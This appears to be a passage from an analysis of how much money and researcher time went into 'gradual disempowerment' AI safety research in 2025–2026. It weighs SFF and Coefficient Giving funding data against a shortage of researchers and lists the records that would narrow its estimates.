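There is some evidence that ACS itself wasn't badly short of money. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated what its evaluators would have recommended with another $5 million or $15 million. Several applicants' names are missing from the results, but only one row lists Epistea, the charity that received ACS's 2025 grant, as the recipient. That row shows $50,000 in the smaller scenario and $190,000 in the larger one. Epistea also received grants for other groups, so the row may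 not refer to ACS. If it doesn't, any extra money for ACS was below $100,000, SFF's threshold for publication. Either way, the evaluators would have recommended at most $190,000 of an extra $15 million for ACS, or 1.3%, compared with the 2.1% it received in the actual round.

The opposing case for more funding starts with how quickly attention grew. Within 16 months of the paper's publication, its authors had a place at a leading conference and had been involved in three workshops with speakers from several large AI companies. Yet in 2025 the field spent at least $500 on other AI safety work for every dollar it spent on work labelled as gradual disempowerment research. Duvenaud's complaint that nobody had a plausible plan is a reason to fund the research needed to develop one. Even someone who doubts every proposed remedy could support measuring human influence. Nobody appears to have published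 a disempowerment index, more than a year after Duvenaud described the idea.

Delay may also be especially harmful in this field. If people lose bargaining power gradually, the remedies that depend on it, such as taxes on AI companies, become harder to pass each year. Some options could be gone by the time people agree on the best intervention. Coefficient Giving could have made a large difference without changing its priorities much, since 1% of its 2025 total would have been about $4 million, nearly six times the full ACS recommendation.

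The evidence favours a narrower version of this second case. Spending was too low for the basic research that both sides want, but researchers and proposals seem to have been at least as scarce as money. SFF was open to applications, and a Coefficient Giving staff member publicly invited people planning work on power concentration to apply for career funding. By late 2026 there were more funding options. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund includes "post-AGI governance" in its remit and typically makes grants of $10,000–150,000. The new GTR AI Safety Fund has €50 million to spend over three to seven years, and its areas of interest include power concentration and AI's gradual effects on social behaviour. Funders rarely publish rejections, so it is unknown whether they turned down good proposals in 2025.

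If the field is limited mainly by a shortage of people, doubling ACS's budget would achieve less than spending the same money on persuading a few economists, historians and political scientists to switch to gradual disempowerment. One $150,000 grant to such a person for a full year could add more working time than all the autumn 2026 MATS fellows on the labelled streams combined.

### Records that would narrow the range

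The most useful record would be a breakdown of ACS's staff time by project for 2025 and 2026. It would replace the guess about the group's share of work and settle the largest row in the table of labelled work. That guess changes the estimate of ACS's funding by a factor of three. Epistea's 2025 accounts could show how much of the matching pledge ACS claimed by the 31 December deadline. If ACS hired a Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow, the start date would reduce the uncertainty in the 2026 staffing estimate by almost one full-time equivalent.

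A complete list of Coefficient Giving's grants could change the totals more than any further information from ACS. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some very large awards, including a $160 million grant announced in July 2026, so the lack of an entry for gradual disempowerment is only weak evidence that it funded no such work. A single unlisted grant of $1 million would double the high estimate for labelled work in 2025.

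The best evidence on closely related work would be a short survey asking perhaps 50 academics what share of their time they spent on the subject in 2024 and in 2025. The difference between the two years would also be the first direct measure of additional effort. MATS could publish the number of fellows in each stream, and the workshop organisers could release attendance and costs, but exact figures from them would change the total by only about one full-time equivalent.
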